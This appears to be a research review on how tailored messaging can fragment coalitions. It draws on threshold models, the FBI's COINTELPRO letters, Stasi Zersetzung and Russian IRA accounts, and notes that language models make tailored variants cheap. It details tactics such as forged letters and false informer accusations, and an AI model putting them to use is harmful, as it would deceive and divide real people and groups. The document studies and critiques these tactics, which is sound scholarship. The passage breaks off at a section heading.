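# Personalized messaging and the fragmentation of collective action

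## How groups act together and how messages can divide them

Collective action is effort by many people towards a goal that none of them can reach alone, as in strikes, boycotts, election campaigns and street protests. The people who take part seldom agree about everything, so most collective action involves a coalition, meaning groups or individuals with partly different interests who act together for a shared aim. Fragmentation is the loss of some of a coalition's ability to act because it splits, its members stop trusting each other, or too many of them don't take part.

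Opponents can try to fragment a coalition by sending messages to its members. A generic message has the same wording for everyone. The sender of a personalized, or tailored, message fits its content to facts about one person or group. Writers used to spend time tailoring each version, but language models now produce the versions at almost no cost. Tailoring may or may not also make a message better at splitting a coalition, depending on what holds the coalition together.

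### Why a common interest is not enough

In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson attacked economists' long-held assumption that people with a common interest would act to further it. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, restates the argument with an example about farmers. Suppose everyone who grows a certain crop would gain from a tariff on imports, and a farm organization needs dues to lobby for one. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he has paid, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. If he cares only about his own income, he keeps his money. When every farmer reasons this way, nobody lobbies, and all are worse off than if all had paid.

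The problem grows with the size of the group. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever he does for the group, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. Olson concluded that large groups act together only when they have selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person did his share. Unions have used picket lines and the closed shop, a rule that makes membership a condition of employment. Farm organizations have deducted their dues from the rebates farmers receive from cooperatives. In small groups, and in large ones made up of small ones, the approval of friends partly serves the same purpose.

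Olson's farmer prefers to stay out whatever the others do, but many strikers and protesters would gladly take part if enough others did. The game theorist Michael Suk-Young Chwe calls this a coordination problem. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) points out that free riding stops only when people's motives change, for instance through penalties, whereas people can solve a coordination problem with the motives they already have, once they are confident that enough others will join. They need not all want the same thing either. Chwe imagines a protest of militants who will march with a few companions, moderates who want a respectable number, and hangers-on who just like big crowds.

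An opponent can therefore attack a member's reason for contributing or the member's belief that others will turn up. A message can destroy that belief even in someone who still fully supports the cause.

### Participation thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's participation threshold as the number of others who must take part before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person, so two people with the same threshold may have very different politics. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, since they have more to lose if few others walk out.

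Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 potential rioters in a square. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the first person would riot alone because everybody else would be waiting for at least two rioters.

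In general, let F(x) be the share of the group with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) the share taking part at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when r no longer changes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state that for everyone in a group of N people to join, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less, for every number L from 0 to N − 1. Granovetter's first crowd just meets this condition, with exactly L + 1 such people for each L.

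Other groups have more starters than they need. Suppose 20 people have threshold 0 and 80 have threshold 10. The 20 start, and the 80 follow at once. If an opponent persuades 5 of the 20 to stay home whatever happens, 15 still start and all 80 still join, so participation falls only from 100 to 95. If the opponent persuades 11 of the 20, only 9 start, which is too few for the 80 to join, and the action ends with 9 participants.

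| Group | Who changes | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0 to 99 | nobody | 100 |
| Thresholds 0 to 99 | the person with threshold 1 now needs 2 | 1 |
| Thresholds 0 to 99 | the person with threshold 99 refuses | 99 |
| 20 at 0, 80 at 10 | 5 of the 20 refuse | 95 |
| 20 at 0, 80 at 10 | 10 of the 20 refuse | 90 |
| 20 at 0, 80 at 10 | 11 of the 20 refuse | 9 |
| 20 at 0, 80 at 10 | 11 of the 80 refuse | 89 |

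In each of the last two rows, a message has changed the minds of 11 people out of 100, so a survey would find the same average effect. Yet one group carries on with 89 people and the other collapses. A message's effect on a group therefore depends on the distribution of thresholds and on which people changed their minds, as well as on the average persuasion effect.

Granovetter also found sharp jumps in cases less contrived than the crowd where a single person makes all the difference. Suppose the thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is small, hardly anyone riots. As it increases, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2.

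Later work suggests that real groups are less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko let people deviate slightly from their thresholds, joining a little early or dropping out by chance. In one of their settings, an average error rate of only 3 percent removed most of the unpredictability, because someone with threshold 2 will sometimes join when only one other person has, which closes a gap in the sequence of thresholds. Chwe (1996), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, likewise concluded that the classic bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is. In the journal version three years later, Chwe traced the extreme sensitivity to early joiners largely to an assumption that communication never runs both ways. People who can talk to each other do not have to wait and watch. An opponent would probably gain little by winning over one well-placed person in a large movement, but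 could gain more by winning over most of the people who usually go first.

### Common knowledge

Thresholds concern what people see others do. Before a strike or a march begins, people can't yet see others act, so they have to rely on what they think others know and intend. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

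Chwe gives the example of two colleagues standing at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement calls to them both to get off for a drink, and each wants to go only if the other does. If one of them hears the call but cannot tell whether the other did, he stays on. He also stays on if he sees that she heard it but does not know whether she saw him hear it, because she may stay on in case he missed it. If their eyes meet as the friend calls, neither has these doubts, and both get off.

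Governments have used the same gap. When Anwar Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977, after it had been fixed for years, major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly mixed in cheaper corn flour. Chwe observes that people could notice their own loaves had shrunk but could not be sure how many others had noticed.

People can badly misjudge each other's views for years. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 percent believed that most white people in their area did.

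Friendship networks matter for collective action because they determine who can be sure of whom. Chwe's 1996 paper showed that cliques, groups in which everyone knows everyone, form the common knowledge that collective action needs. For example, suppose each of four people will act only if at least three of them do, and each knows only their friends' thresholds. If the friendships form a square, each person has two friends and so knows of three willing people, including themselves. Nobody acts, because nobody can be sure that their friends also know of three. If the same number of friendships instead forms a triangle, with the fourth person attached to one corner, the three people in the triangle can count on each other, and they act. They could no longer do so if any side of the triangle were removed.

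### Tailored content, targeted delivery and deception

During the 1996 Republican presidential primary in the United States, a telephone firm working for Bob Dole's campaign made more than ten thousand calls to Iowa voters, attacking the flat-tax plan of his rival Steve Forbes. The callers said they were from "Iowa Farm Families". When critics objected, a spokesman for Dole replied that the calls had mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Chwe answers that the wording did not matter, because someone who sees a commercial knows that many others are seeing it, while someone who receives a call does not know who else got one.

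By the spokesman's account, the content of those calls was generic. They went privately to selected people and gave a false sender's name. Tailoring is fitting what a message says to its audience, targeting is choosing who receives it, and deception is misleading people about the facts, the sender or the sender's purpose. When a political campaign uses data about individuals to target them, the practice is called microtargeting. Tailoring, targeting and deception can each occur without the others. A union opponent might mail an identical leaflet only to wavering members, which is targeting without tailoring. A speaker in a full hall might address the night shift's worries and then the day shift's, which is tailoring without targeting because everyone hears both parts. A true letter to one worker about what a strike would cost her is tailored and targeted but not deceptive. A false notice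 to the whole mailing list that tomorrow's march is off is deceptive but neither tailored nor targeted.

Personalized messages supposedly have the advantages of fitting the recipient and being private from other group members. The fit comes from the content, but the privacy comes from how the message is delivered, so a generic message can be private too.

In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues draw a similar distinction for advertising, between harm from an advertisement's content and harm from the context in which someone sees it. Readers of a printed newspaper all see the same advertisements, so a financial adviser can report a fraudulent tax scheme that would never have fooled him. Online, he may never see it. Milano and colleagues call this loss of a shared view epistemic fragmentation. It is a condition of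 audiences, and a coalition can have it for a long time without breaking up. But it removes a defence, because members cannot compare or rebut a message that only one of them has received.

The third and newest advantage is low cost per message. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) describes how a sender can now generate thousands of variants, test them against each other and aim each at a small segment with its own fears and grievances. Ferrara argues that this "undermines collective rebuttal", because communities may not see the same claims and corrections may miss the people who most need them. This is a plausible account of what senders can now do, but only evidence about groups can show whether they break up as a result.

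Privacy also has a disadvantage for the sender. Some ways of dividing a group work only if members know that the others received the message too, and they don't know this when they can't compare messages.

### Five routes to fragmentation

*External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements*, by the sociologist Gary Marx (1979), is an early catalogue of the ways governments tried to weaken American movements. It lists, among others, damage to morale, "derecruitment", internal conflict and sabotage of particular events. The methods that work through messages, taken together with the theory above, fall into five routes.

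An opponent can divide a coalition by raising a wedge issue, a question on which its members disagree. A tenants' campaign, for example, may unite people with opposite views on immigration, and it holds together as long as immigration stays off the agenda. Raising the issue makes membership less attractive to one side or the other. Election campaigns have used wedge issues heavily. Tailoring messages should help the opponent, who can pick for each faction the question that most separates it from its partners. Private delivery also lets the opponent tell each faction that the other is getting its way. Raising an issue publicly has a different advantage, since it can force the coalition's leaders to answer in front of everybody.

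Messages can lower people's expectations of others' turnout without changing their thresholds for joining. Marx lists a crude version, in which someone falsely announces that an event has been cancelled or moved. Knowing who a person's friends are could make this tactic more effective. Granovetter considers someone who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has, and who gives friends twice the weight of strangers. If 48 people have joined, including 15 of his 20 friends, the crowd looks 52.5 percent active to him, and he joins. If the 48 include only 10 of his friends, it looks 48.3 percent active, and he does not. A message about his friends could therefore keep him away where a message about the crowd would not. However, people who hear a public forecast of a poor turnout also know that others have heard it and may stay home because of it, an effect that a private forecast lacks.

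The third route is to breed distrust, for example by spreading the suspicion that some members are informers. Marx noted that this suspicion spreads by itself, because members who believe there is an informer can suspect anyone and accuse each other in ordinary quarrels. In the four-person example, distrust between two friends was enough to stop three people from acting. Tailoring probably matters more here than on the other routes, because a believable accusation needs names, dates and some knowledge of old resentments, and sending it privately keeps the accused from answering it.

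Separate offers to factions reverse Olson's selective incentives by rewarding those who leave the group. An employer might offer skilled workers a raise if they return to work before the other strikers. Such offers are inherently tailored, and secrecy lets the sender make incompatible promises to different factions. Laboratory games of divide and rule reproduce a simple version of this tactic. Cheap text helps less here because someone still has to pay for what is offered. Paying one faction can also have unintended effects. Marx reports that the CIA funded moderate student, labour and church groups, which may have hurt more radical ones. But the money for the National Student Association may also have helped build the networks that the later student movement used.

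Finally, an opponent can discourage participation directly, by stressing its risks and sacrifices or by making it seem pointless. Demobilization occurs when people stop taking part without changing what they believe. Marx describes how opponents approached activists' employers, parents and spouses, hoping they would apply the pressure. He also cites an estimate that labour spying was a major factor in the one-third fall in American union membership between 1920 and 1929. An opponent can tailor a message to what a particular person stands to lose, and can do this cheaply enough to reach every member. Such pressure sometimes has the opposite effect. Marx observes that attention from the authorities may convince activists that they are a real threat and bind them more closely together.

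### What would show that a message split a coalition

Most research on persuasion measures how far a message changed an individual's opinion or stated willingness to act. The threshold examples show why these measures are not enough to establish that a message split a coalition. That requires a group-level outcome, such as how many people went on strike, whether two organizations still held their joint march, or whether one of them left the alliance.

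One also needs a comparison group that did not receive the message. If the claim is about tailoring, the comparison must also include groups that received a generic message through the same channel, or the effect of private delivery will be mistaken for an effect of tailoring. The comparison has to cover many groups, ideally with messages assigned at random, because similar groups can behave differently by chance. Granovetter imagined a city where people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent and crowds of 100 form at random. He calculated that about half of those crowds would end with one rioter or none, even though their circumstances were the same as the other crowds'. Someone who sent a calming message to one such crowd and saw it go home would therefore learn very little about the message's effect.

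The hardest part of showing that messages divided a group is ruling out splits that would have happened anyway, since activists also quarrel without outside influence. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) defines infighting as dissent or debate among activists over how to understand a movement's past, present or future. Its examples range from W. E. B. Du Bois's criticism of Booker T. Washington to a writer's attack on conservative gay people a hundred years later. Infighting does not always damage a movement. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* notes that scholars used to treat factionalism as a fatal mistake but now find its effects more varied.

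Marx asked whether small radical groups split because the authorities try to divide them or because such groups tend to split anyway. He looked at periods when the authorities had eased off. The FBI, the American federal police agency, gave up domestic intelligence between 1924 and 1936, but movements did not suddenly become more effective. Nor did they flourish after 1975, when the FBI and local police cut back again. Marx concluded that many of the failures the authorities wanted would probably have happened anyway, though perhaps later or to a lesser degree. The comparison is rough, because the Great Depression fell in the first period and the end of the Vietnam War had removed the main cause of protest by the second.

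The effects of outside pressure and internal weakness are also hard to separate because opponents look for weak groups to target. *Killing Social Movements from the Outside and the Inside* (Davenport, 2014) combines three external causes of a movement's end with five internal ones, and argues that governments try to aggravate the faults they believe a group already has. Coalitions that received divisive messages were therefore often weaker than others before the first message arrived. A convincing study has to record quarrels, membership and attendance beforehand, and show that the split came sooner or went deeper than in groups that had been just as divided.

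## How the FBI and the Stasi set activists against each other

The FBI and the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, left unusually full records of their Cold War attempts to break up political groups. They wrote down what they knew about a group's members, what they planned to send them and what they hoped would happen next. These files often describe quarrels that existed before a message was sent, which helps in judging whether a group would have split anyway. The files are less reliable about results, because officers had good reason to report success.

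COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was the FBI's name for five secret campaigns against American political groups between 1956 and 1971. They targeted the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, "white hate" groups such as the Ku Klux Klan, "black nationalist" groups, and the New Left. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the campaigns in 1975 and 1976. Its staff studied more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents for *COINTELPRO* (1976), part of Book III of the Church Committee's Final Report. The FBI had approved 2,370 actions, and it designed about 28 percent of them to set a group's members against each other or to make enemies of groups that might have become allies.

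### From an informer's report to a letter

A local FBI office learned from informers and wiretaps which people disliked or suspected each other. "Before you can engage in counterintelligence you must have intelligence," said George Moore, whose section ran two of the campaigns. The office then proposed a letter to exploit the quarrel, explained its purpose to headquarters and waited for approval. Agents wrote on shop-bought stationery and often imitated the spelling and slang they expected of the supposed sender.

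In one case, two informers reported that a man had been asking suspiciously about his wife and the Black men in ACTION, a biracial civil rights group where she was an officer. The informers did not know whether he had any reason to worry. The FBI sent him an anonymous letter telling him his suspicions were right, hoping that ACTION and a women's peace organization would lose one of their leaders to trouble at home. Four months later the local office reported that the couple had separated, though it conceded that the letter was probably not the only cause.

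Agents also spread false stories that a member was an informer, a trick known as a "snitch jacket". A draft counsellor in San Diego happened to be present when federal agents arrested one man for evading the draft, and he had been at another man's hiding place just before that man was arrested. A real informer remarked on the coincidence at a meeting, and these true facts made the false accusation believable. The local FBI office reported that the counsellor's colleagues had "completely ostracized" him.

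Other material was much less personal. The Bureau kept mailing Jewish Communists clippings about Soviet mistreatment of Jews, and sent fifty copies of one article defending the Vietnam War to professors and antiwar activists.

The FBI began its campaign against Black nationalists in 1967, and the first goal was to "prevent a coalition" of militant groups. The following year, the FBI began targeting the Black Panther Party, known for its armed members and its free breakfasts for children. It eventually directed 233 actions at the party, about four-fifths of the campaign's total, according to the Church Committee's *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*, another part of Book III.

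### The letter to Jeff Fort

In December 1968 the FBI's Chicago office learned that the Panthers wanted the support of the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed street gang, and that the Rangers' leader, Jeff Fort, was resisting. Fort had heard that someone was questioning his commitment to Black people, and said he would "take care of" whoever it was. The office proposed an anonymous letter blaming two leaders of the Chicago Panthers. The office expected the letter to stiffen Fort's resistance and perhaps lead him to take revenge.

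The two groups fell out on their own before FBI headquarters approved anything. According to one report, a Ranger shot a Panther on about 18 December, and the police arrested twelve Panthers and five Rangers. That night about thirty Panthers, including their leaders Fred Hampton and Bobby Rush, went to the Rangers' headquarters. Fort had his men parade their machine guns, then discussed a merger with the visitors. Fort and Hampton each wanted the other's group to join his own. A second meeting, on 26 December, broke up in an argument. The next day Fort phoned Hampton and gave the Panthers one more day to join the Rangers, and Hampton gave him the same deadline to join the Panthers.

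The Chicago office now proposed a harsher letter. Its supposed author, "a black brother you don't know", told Fort that the Panthers' leaders blamed him for blocking their plans, that "there's supposed to be a hit out for you", and that he knew what he would do in Fort's place. The office hoped that Fort's retaliation would disrupt the Panthers or lead to "reprisals" against their leaders. It also considered warning the Panthers of an alleged Ranger plot, but dropped the idea because it thought the Panthers were less likely than the Rangers to respond with violence.

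FBI director J. Edgar Hoover authorized the letter on 30 January 1969. By then each group had ordered the other off its territory, Hampton and Fort had contradicted each other on a radio programme, and Hampton had said publicly that Fort had threatened to kill him. The letter therefore came too late to prevent an alliance and could at most have helped keep the groups apart.

The Panthers and Rangers clashed again later, but the Committee's staff found no evidence that the letter was why, and they record no claim by the Bureau that it had worked. Rush gave them another possible explanation for a confrontation in April. He said that William O'Neal, a Panther who was later revealed to be an FBI informer, had told armed Panthers that Rangers had shot one of their members and insisted that they retaliate. Nobody confirmed this account. If it is true, a trusted member's lie had a more direct effect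 than the anonymous letter.

The evidence of an effect is better in San Diego, where the Panthers had a rival in US, a Black nationalist organization led by Ron Karenga. US members had killed two Panthers in Los Angeles in January 1969. In late March the San Diego Panthers' leader said that his members would not hold a grudge, and the two sides began to talk. The FBI knew this when it mailed cartoons that ridiculed the Panthers and appeared to come from US. On 4 April Panthers chased US members out of a park, and US members broke into a Panther class and roughed up a woman. An informer said the cartoons were "really shaking up the BPP", and the FBI's local office took credit for the clashes. The timing is consistent with an effect, since the two sides had a truce before the cartoons arrived, but the Committee could not trace any particular act of violence in the feud to the FBI.

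The cartoons were not very personalized. An earlier one in the series had gone to five Panthers and two underground newspapers. If they broke the truce, it was probably because the Panthers believed US had sent them.

### The letters to Newton and Cleaver

Huey Newton, a founder of the Black Panther Party, was in prison in California until August 1970. Eldridge Cleaver, one of its best-known leaders, was in exile in Algiers. They could not meet, so they relied on letters, messengers and telephone calls. The FBI's Los Angeles office later described their "distance and lack of personal contact" as an opportunity.

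In March 1970 the FBI began trying to permanently divide the followers of the Black Panther leaders Eldridge Cleaver and Huey Newton. It sent Cleaver an anonymous letter saying that Panther leaders in California were undermining him. Cleaver assumed it came from Connie Matthews, the party's representative in Scandinavia, and the FBI learned that the letter had led him to expel three of the party's international representatives.

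Encouraged, headquarters wrote a second letter in Matthews's style to David Hilliard, the party's chief of staff in Oakland, suggesting that Cleaver had "tripped out" and that Hilliard should act. The FBI's attaché in Paris had orders to hold it until Matthews was passing through the city after a visit to Algiers, so that the postmark would fit. In May a senior Panther took copies to Algiers, where the Panthers compared them with the first letter and saw that something was wrong. Some suspected the FBI or the CIA, but a later Bureau memo said suspicion had settled on Panthers in Europe.

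On the day Newton left prison, an informer in Philadelphia distributed a forged party directive that praised Hilliard and Cleaver and belittled Newton. FBI headquarters then approved sending Newton a copy, with a note from an indignant "community worker". Other letters used real disagreements. The party officially opposed drugs, so the FBI wrote to Newton about Cleaver's dealings with Timothy Leary, who had escaped from prison while serving a sentence for marijuana possession and wanted asylum in Algiers.

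In December 1970 the party held a convention in Washington that left most delegates dissatisfied. The FBI sent Cleaver a string of complaints about Newton's leadership, supposedly from people such as a white student radical and the party's Puerto Rican allies in Chicago. It also sent him another letter in the name of Matthews, by now Newton's secretary, saying that they must get rid of either Newton or the disloyal members.

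In late January 1971, FBI headquarters noted that Newton was disciplining senior Panthers and took part of the credit. A few days later it gave 29 field offices eight days to propose more ways to disrupt the party. One new letter warned Newton's brother Melvin that Cleaver's followers planned to have Newton killed. It contained details from the FBI's wiretaps, and Melvin told Newton that someone inside the party must have written it. Newton reportedly concluded that the party had an informer. Another letter blamed a Panther's recent death on the party's infighting, though the FBI knew this was false.

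On 26 February Cleaver criticized recent expulsions in a television interview and called for Hilliard's removal. Newton expelled Cleaver and the party's entire Algiers section. On 25 March FBI headquarters declared the operation a success because Newton and Cleaver's differences now seemed "irreconcilable", and proposed making Newton expel Hilliard and two others next. Kathleen Cleaver, who had been in Algiers with her husband, testified in 1976 about the letters and the situation around them: "We did not know who to believe".

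### Zersetzung in East Germany

The Stasi called its version of this work *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"). In East Germany's first decades, the Stasi mostly arrested opponents. By the mid-1970s the government had joined the United Nations and promised in the Helsinki agreement to respect human rights, and it wanted a form of repression that foreigners would be less likely to notice. *Zersetzung* (2024), by the LAkD, the Brandenburg state office that deals with the dictatorship's legacy, quotes the definition in the Stasi's Directive 1/76. Officers were to provoke, exploit and deepen differences among "hostile-negative forces" in order to splinter, paralyse, disorganize and isolate them.

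The Stasi's work began with informers. In the opening part of the directive, translated as *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of "Operational Cases"* (1976), Mielke, the head of the Stasi, told officers to establish "who is who" in each area they watched. The Stasi-Mediathek archive page *Richtlinie Nr. 1/76* (1976) describes how officers could use this knowledge. To ruin someone's reputation, they were to mix true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. They could arrange failures at work to undermine a person's confidence, and in groups they tried to create envy, rivalry and suspicion. They had to draw up detailed plans beforehand, and the minister or his deputy had to approve any plan that targeted groups or prominent people.

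A case from Jena shows that these tactics depended little on writing. In November 1976 the Stasi arrested several members of a circle of dissidents but deliberately did not arrest Siegfried Reiprich. It spread hints that he was an informer, while interrogators told the prisoners, or led them to believe, that he had testified against them. After the Stasi deported the prisoners to West Germany, some of them discussed their suspicions in public. The rumour disappeared completely only when the Stasi's files became public.

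In Berlin in 1983, the Stasi attacked a church peace group through its pastor. It circulated photomontages suggesting that she was having an affair. When she went to the police, the Stasi had them question her friends, relatives and even strangers, which spread the story further. It also sent many of its staff to the group's public meetings to steer and stifle the discussion, aiming to bore people who had come for an open debate.

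Another Stasi operation failed when its victims compared the postcards they had received. The postcards answered people's small ads in the name of the dissident Wolfgang Templin. For weeks strangers turned up at his home to trade and were angry when he did not want to. Templin collected their postcards, and later visitors calmed down more easily once they saw the ones he already had. When someone announced a delivery of live chicks and detectives came to ask about his business, Templin made the story public. The West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported it, and the Stasi stopped.

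### Informers and later trust

In 2007 the official responsible for the Stasi files in Saxony estimated that Zersetzung had done lasting harm to about 5,000 people. The wider effects of informing are harder to measure, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places where people already distrusted the state or each other.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) dealt with this problem by using administrative borders. Places on either side of a border are usually similar, but the Stasi's organization could lead it to recruit more heavily on one side. The paper used these differences in recruitment to study trust after German reunification. Where there had been more informers per inhabitant, people trusted each other and public institutions less, and the difference persisted. Incomes and self-employment were also lower, and unemployment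 was higher. An earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also found lower trust, using jumps in the number of informers per inhabitant at state borders.

The spying had a modest effect on voting. *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, a summary of the earlier research published by IZA, a labour economics institute, reports that turnout would have been an estimated 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying.

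The design is credible only if nothing else that affects trust changed at the same borders. Even if that condition holds, the study is about the number of informers, many of whom only reported on people and never spread rumours. Some of the effect may have come later, when people read their files and learned who had informed on them. Lower trust in a population also does not show that particular coalitions broke up. In 1989, while informers were still widespread, East Germans joined mass protests that helped bring down the government.

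### Did the letters cause the Panthers' split?

There is a good case that the Panthers would have split even without the FBI. Cleaver wanted the party to move towards guerrilla war, while Newton, once out of prison, put more emphasis on breakfasts, clinics and other services. Some New York Panthers were closer to Cleaver, and Newton expelled a group of them after they published a letter critical of the leadership. The expulsions Cleaver complained about on television had really taken place. The party was also short of money.

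However, the letters clearly affected some of the steps towards the split. The FBI had evidence of this from informers among the Panthers and from conversations it overheard. By its account, one forged letter led to three expulsions, and another prompted Cleaver to telephone Newton. The letters also contributed to Newton's fear of informers, which probably made him quicker to expel people. But it is impossible to know what would have happened in 1971 without the letters, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the real disputes they were about.

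The Bureau's own assessment of its actions is weak evidence. Field offices had to report results, usually every ninety days, and were told to claim credit whenever the cause was in doubt. Agents who reported a good result often received a commendation or a bonus. Even so, the offices reported results for only 527 actions, or 22 percent. Some effects surely went unnoticed, but the famous cases are not typical of the other 78 percent.

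In *How Social Movements Die* (2014), the political scientist Christian Davenport attributes the end of the Republic of New Africa to a combination of police pressure and factional disputes. The organization was founded in Detroit in 1968 and wanted an independent Black nation in the American South. Davenport drew on police files that covered its ordinary meetings as well as raids and arrests. In his account, leaders try to prepare their members for the repression they expect and to maintain trust, while the authorities try to disrupt both efforts. Repression does the most damage when it takes a form the group has not prepared for and when members already doubt each other.

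The account fits the Panthers well, though one organization is not enough to establish how often movements end this way. The letters would probably have had little effect on two leaders who agreed on strategy and could meet to discuss them. They probably hastened the split between Newton and Cleaver and made it harder to repair, but the evidence does not show by how much.

### What the personal details added

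The FBI never compared tailored letters with generic ones sent to similar people in the same way, so its files cannot show how much difference tailoring made. They do show that the personal details mostly served to make a false sender believable, as the operators of covert online accounts try to do today. The Paris postmark supported the forgery in Matthews's name, and the wiretapped details persuaded Melvin Newton that an insider had written to him. Without such details, the recipients could more easily have dismissed the letters as a crank's work.

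The details also took the most work to gather. Many of the letters are short and crude, and a language model could now write them in seconds. But someone would still have to find out when Matthews was travelling through Paris, or that Fort did not know who was insulting him.

The FBI claimed equally impressive results for less personal methods. Its Los Angeles office said that intimidating interviews had halved US's membership. In Miami, the FBI secretly supplied material for a television documentary about the Nation of Islam, a Black religious movement. An estimated 200,000 people watched it, and the FBI reported that the number of visitors at the group's weekly meetings then fell by 50 percent. These figures are as suspect as the claims about letters, but they give no reason to think that tailored letters worked better.

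Some methods worked better when their targets talked to each other. Fourteen FBI offices once simultaneously interviewed contacts of the Revolutionary Union, a radical group, to convince them that informers had reached its upper ranks. Anyone who asked around would have learned of the other visits, which would have made the infiltration more believable. Templin's visitors, by contrast, became less angry when they saw each other's postcards.

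Arrests and violence also did damage that letters could not have done. Reiprich's friends had reason to suspect him because the Stasi had arrested them and left him free. The FBI used the same tactic in Los Angeles after the police released four Panthers but kept their leader in custody, approving a rumour that he was still being held because he had made a deal. Members of US killed four Panthers during the feud in Southern California, and in December 1969 the Chicago police killed Hampton in a raid on his flat. Newton's imprisonment and Cleaver's exile had also created the distance that made the letters to them so hard to check.

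## Covert accounts inside movements, from the Women's March to AI-run operations

The FBI needed informers and wiretaps to learn which activists disliked each other. By 2017 Americans were arguing about politics on Twitter, where anyone could read the arguments and join in under a false name. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg organization controlled by an ally of Vladimir Putin, paid people to do this. In September 2022 Ellen Barry of *The New York Times* reconstructed what the IRA and Russian military intelligence had done to the Women's March, in an article that the Wisconsin Muslim Journal reposted.

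### The posts about Linda Sarsour

More than four million people across the United States joined the first Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump became president. The IRA's writers tried out messages against the march on different audiences, posing as Black women critical of white feminism, conservative women who felt excluded, resentful trans women, and men who mocked the marchers' looks. From 19 January, 46 Russian accounts posted 459 insulting new names for the march, under a hashtag that a right-wing podcaster from Indiana had created. Artyom Baranov, who later worked for a related Russian operation, told Barry that the job was to make readers indignant rather than argue with them.

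The most successful posts attacked Linda Sarsour, one of the march's four co-chairs. Sarsour is a Palestinian American who wears a hijab, and her support for boycotting Israel already divided Democrats in New York. On the evening of the march, @TEN_GOP, an IRA account that posed as a right-wing American from the South, tweeted that she wanted to impose sharia law in the United States. The tweet got 8,046 retweets and 6,256 likes. An hour later an influential right-wing account, @PrisonPlanet, took up the same theme, and the next day 1,157 right-wing accounts published 1,659 posts about it.

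This timing suggests that the IRA started the story but doesn't prove it. Trump had helped popularize the same conspiracy theory during his campaign, so other people could easily have applied it to Sarsour themselves.

Russian accounts kept tweeting about Sarsour for 18 months. Advance Democracy, a nonprofit research group, found 2,642 of these tweets in public archives, an average of about five a day, though they came in uneven bursts. In July 2017 she told a Muslim audience that standing up to unjust government policies was "the best form of jihad", and the following week Russian accounts posted about her 184 times in one day. The total is small compared with what others were writing. On the day after the march alone, the right-wing accounts posted nearly two thirds as many times as the Russian accounts did in 18 months.

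The effect of the posts also depended on who read them. Barry gives large retweet figures only for @TEN_GOP, whose persona was designed for conservatives, few of whom would have belonged to the march's coalition. The accounts posing as Black feminists addressed people who might have belonged to it, but there are no comparable figures for their posts. Any harm the posts about Sarsour caused the coalition was therefore mostly indirect. Sarsour received so much hate mail at work that a colleague carried it to her in shoe boxes. She resigned from that job in February 2017 because she feared she had become a liability. Rachel Timoner, a Brooklyn rabbi, described defending her against racist attacks and then facing a new controversy each time, often over something Sarsour really had said. An outside campaign can make it tiring for allies to stand by a leader, even if they believe none of its claims.

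The IRA tailored the supposed sender more than the message. An FBI letter to Eldridge Cleaver would have meant little to anyone else, but the IRA's @TEN_GOP account could please any number of conservatives at once. The account's writers didn't need to know their readers personally, because they could see what worked from retweets and likes.

### Black activist personas and Facebook ads

The same operators had joined the arguments over Black Lives Matter a year earlier. In *Acting the Part*, Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018) mapped who retweeted whom in 2016 conversations about the movement and police shootings, and found one cluster of accounts that supported the movement and another that opposed it. The 29 IRA accounts they identified appeared in both clusters, posing as activists in one and as their conservative critics in the other.

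*Black Trolls Matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022) analysed 5.2 million IRA tweets to see which personas drew the most engagement. Posing as a Black activist predicted engagement better than any other factor examined. Earlier research had missed this because it grouped Black personas with other left-leaning ones. The accounts therefore won an audience among people they could have tried to divide or discourage. However, retweets are poor evidence that the accounts divided anyone, since many people would have shared the same words from a real activist.

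The IRA could also buy Facebook ads aimed at a chosen audience. For *The Stealth Media?* (2018), Kim, Hsu and colleagues used a tracking tool to collect five million ads shown to 9,519 people in the six weeks before the 2016 election. Many of the ads on divisive issues came from groups with almost no public record, and about one in six of those groups later turned out to be run by the IRA.

Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads*, showed IRA ads to representative samples of Americans and asked whether they approved of them, believed them or would report them. People with different politics often gave very different answers. The IRA had aimed many of these ads at groups with a grievance about the ad's subject, using the interests and other categories that Facebook offered to all advertisers. So people who would have reported an ad were less likely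 to see it, which is the loss of a shared view that Milano and colleagues warned about. But the IRA was targeting groups, and thousands of people could fall into the same category and get the same ad.

### How the Women's March divided

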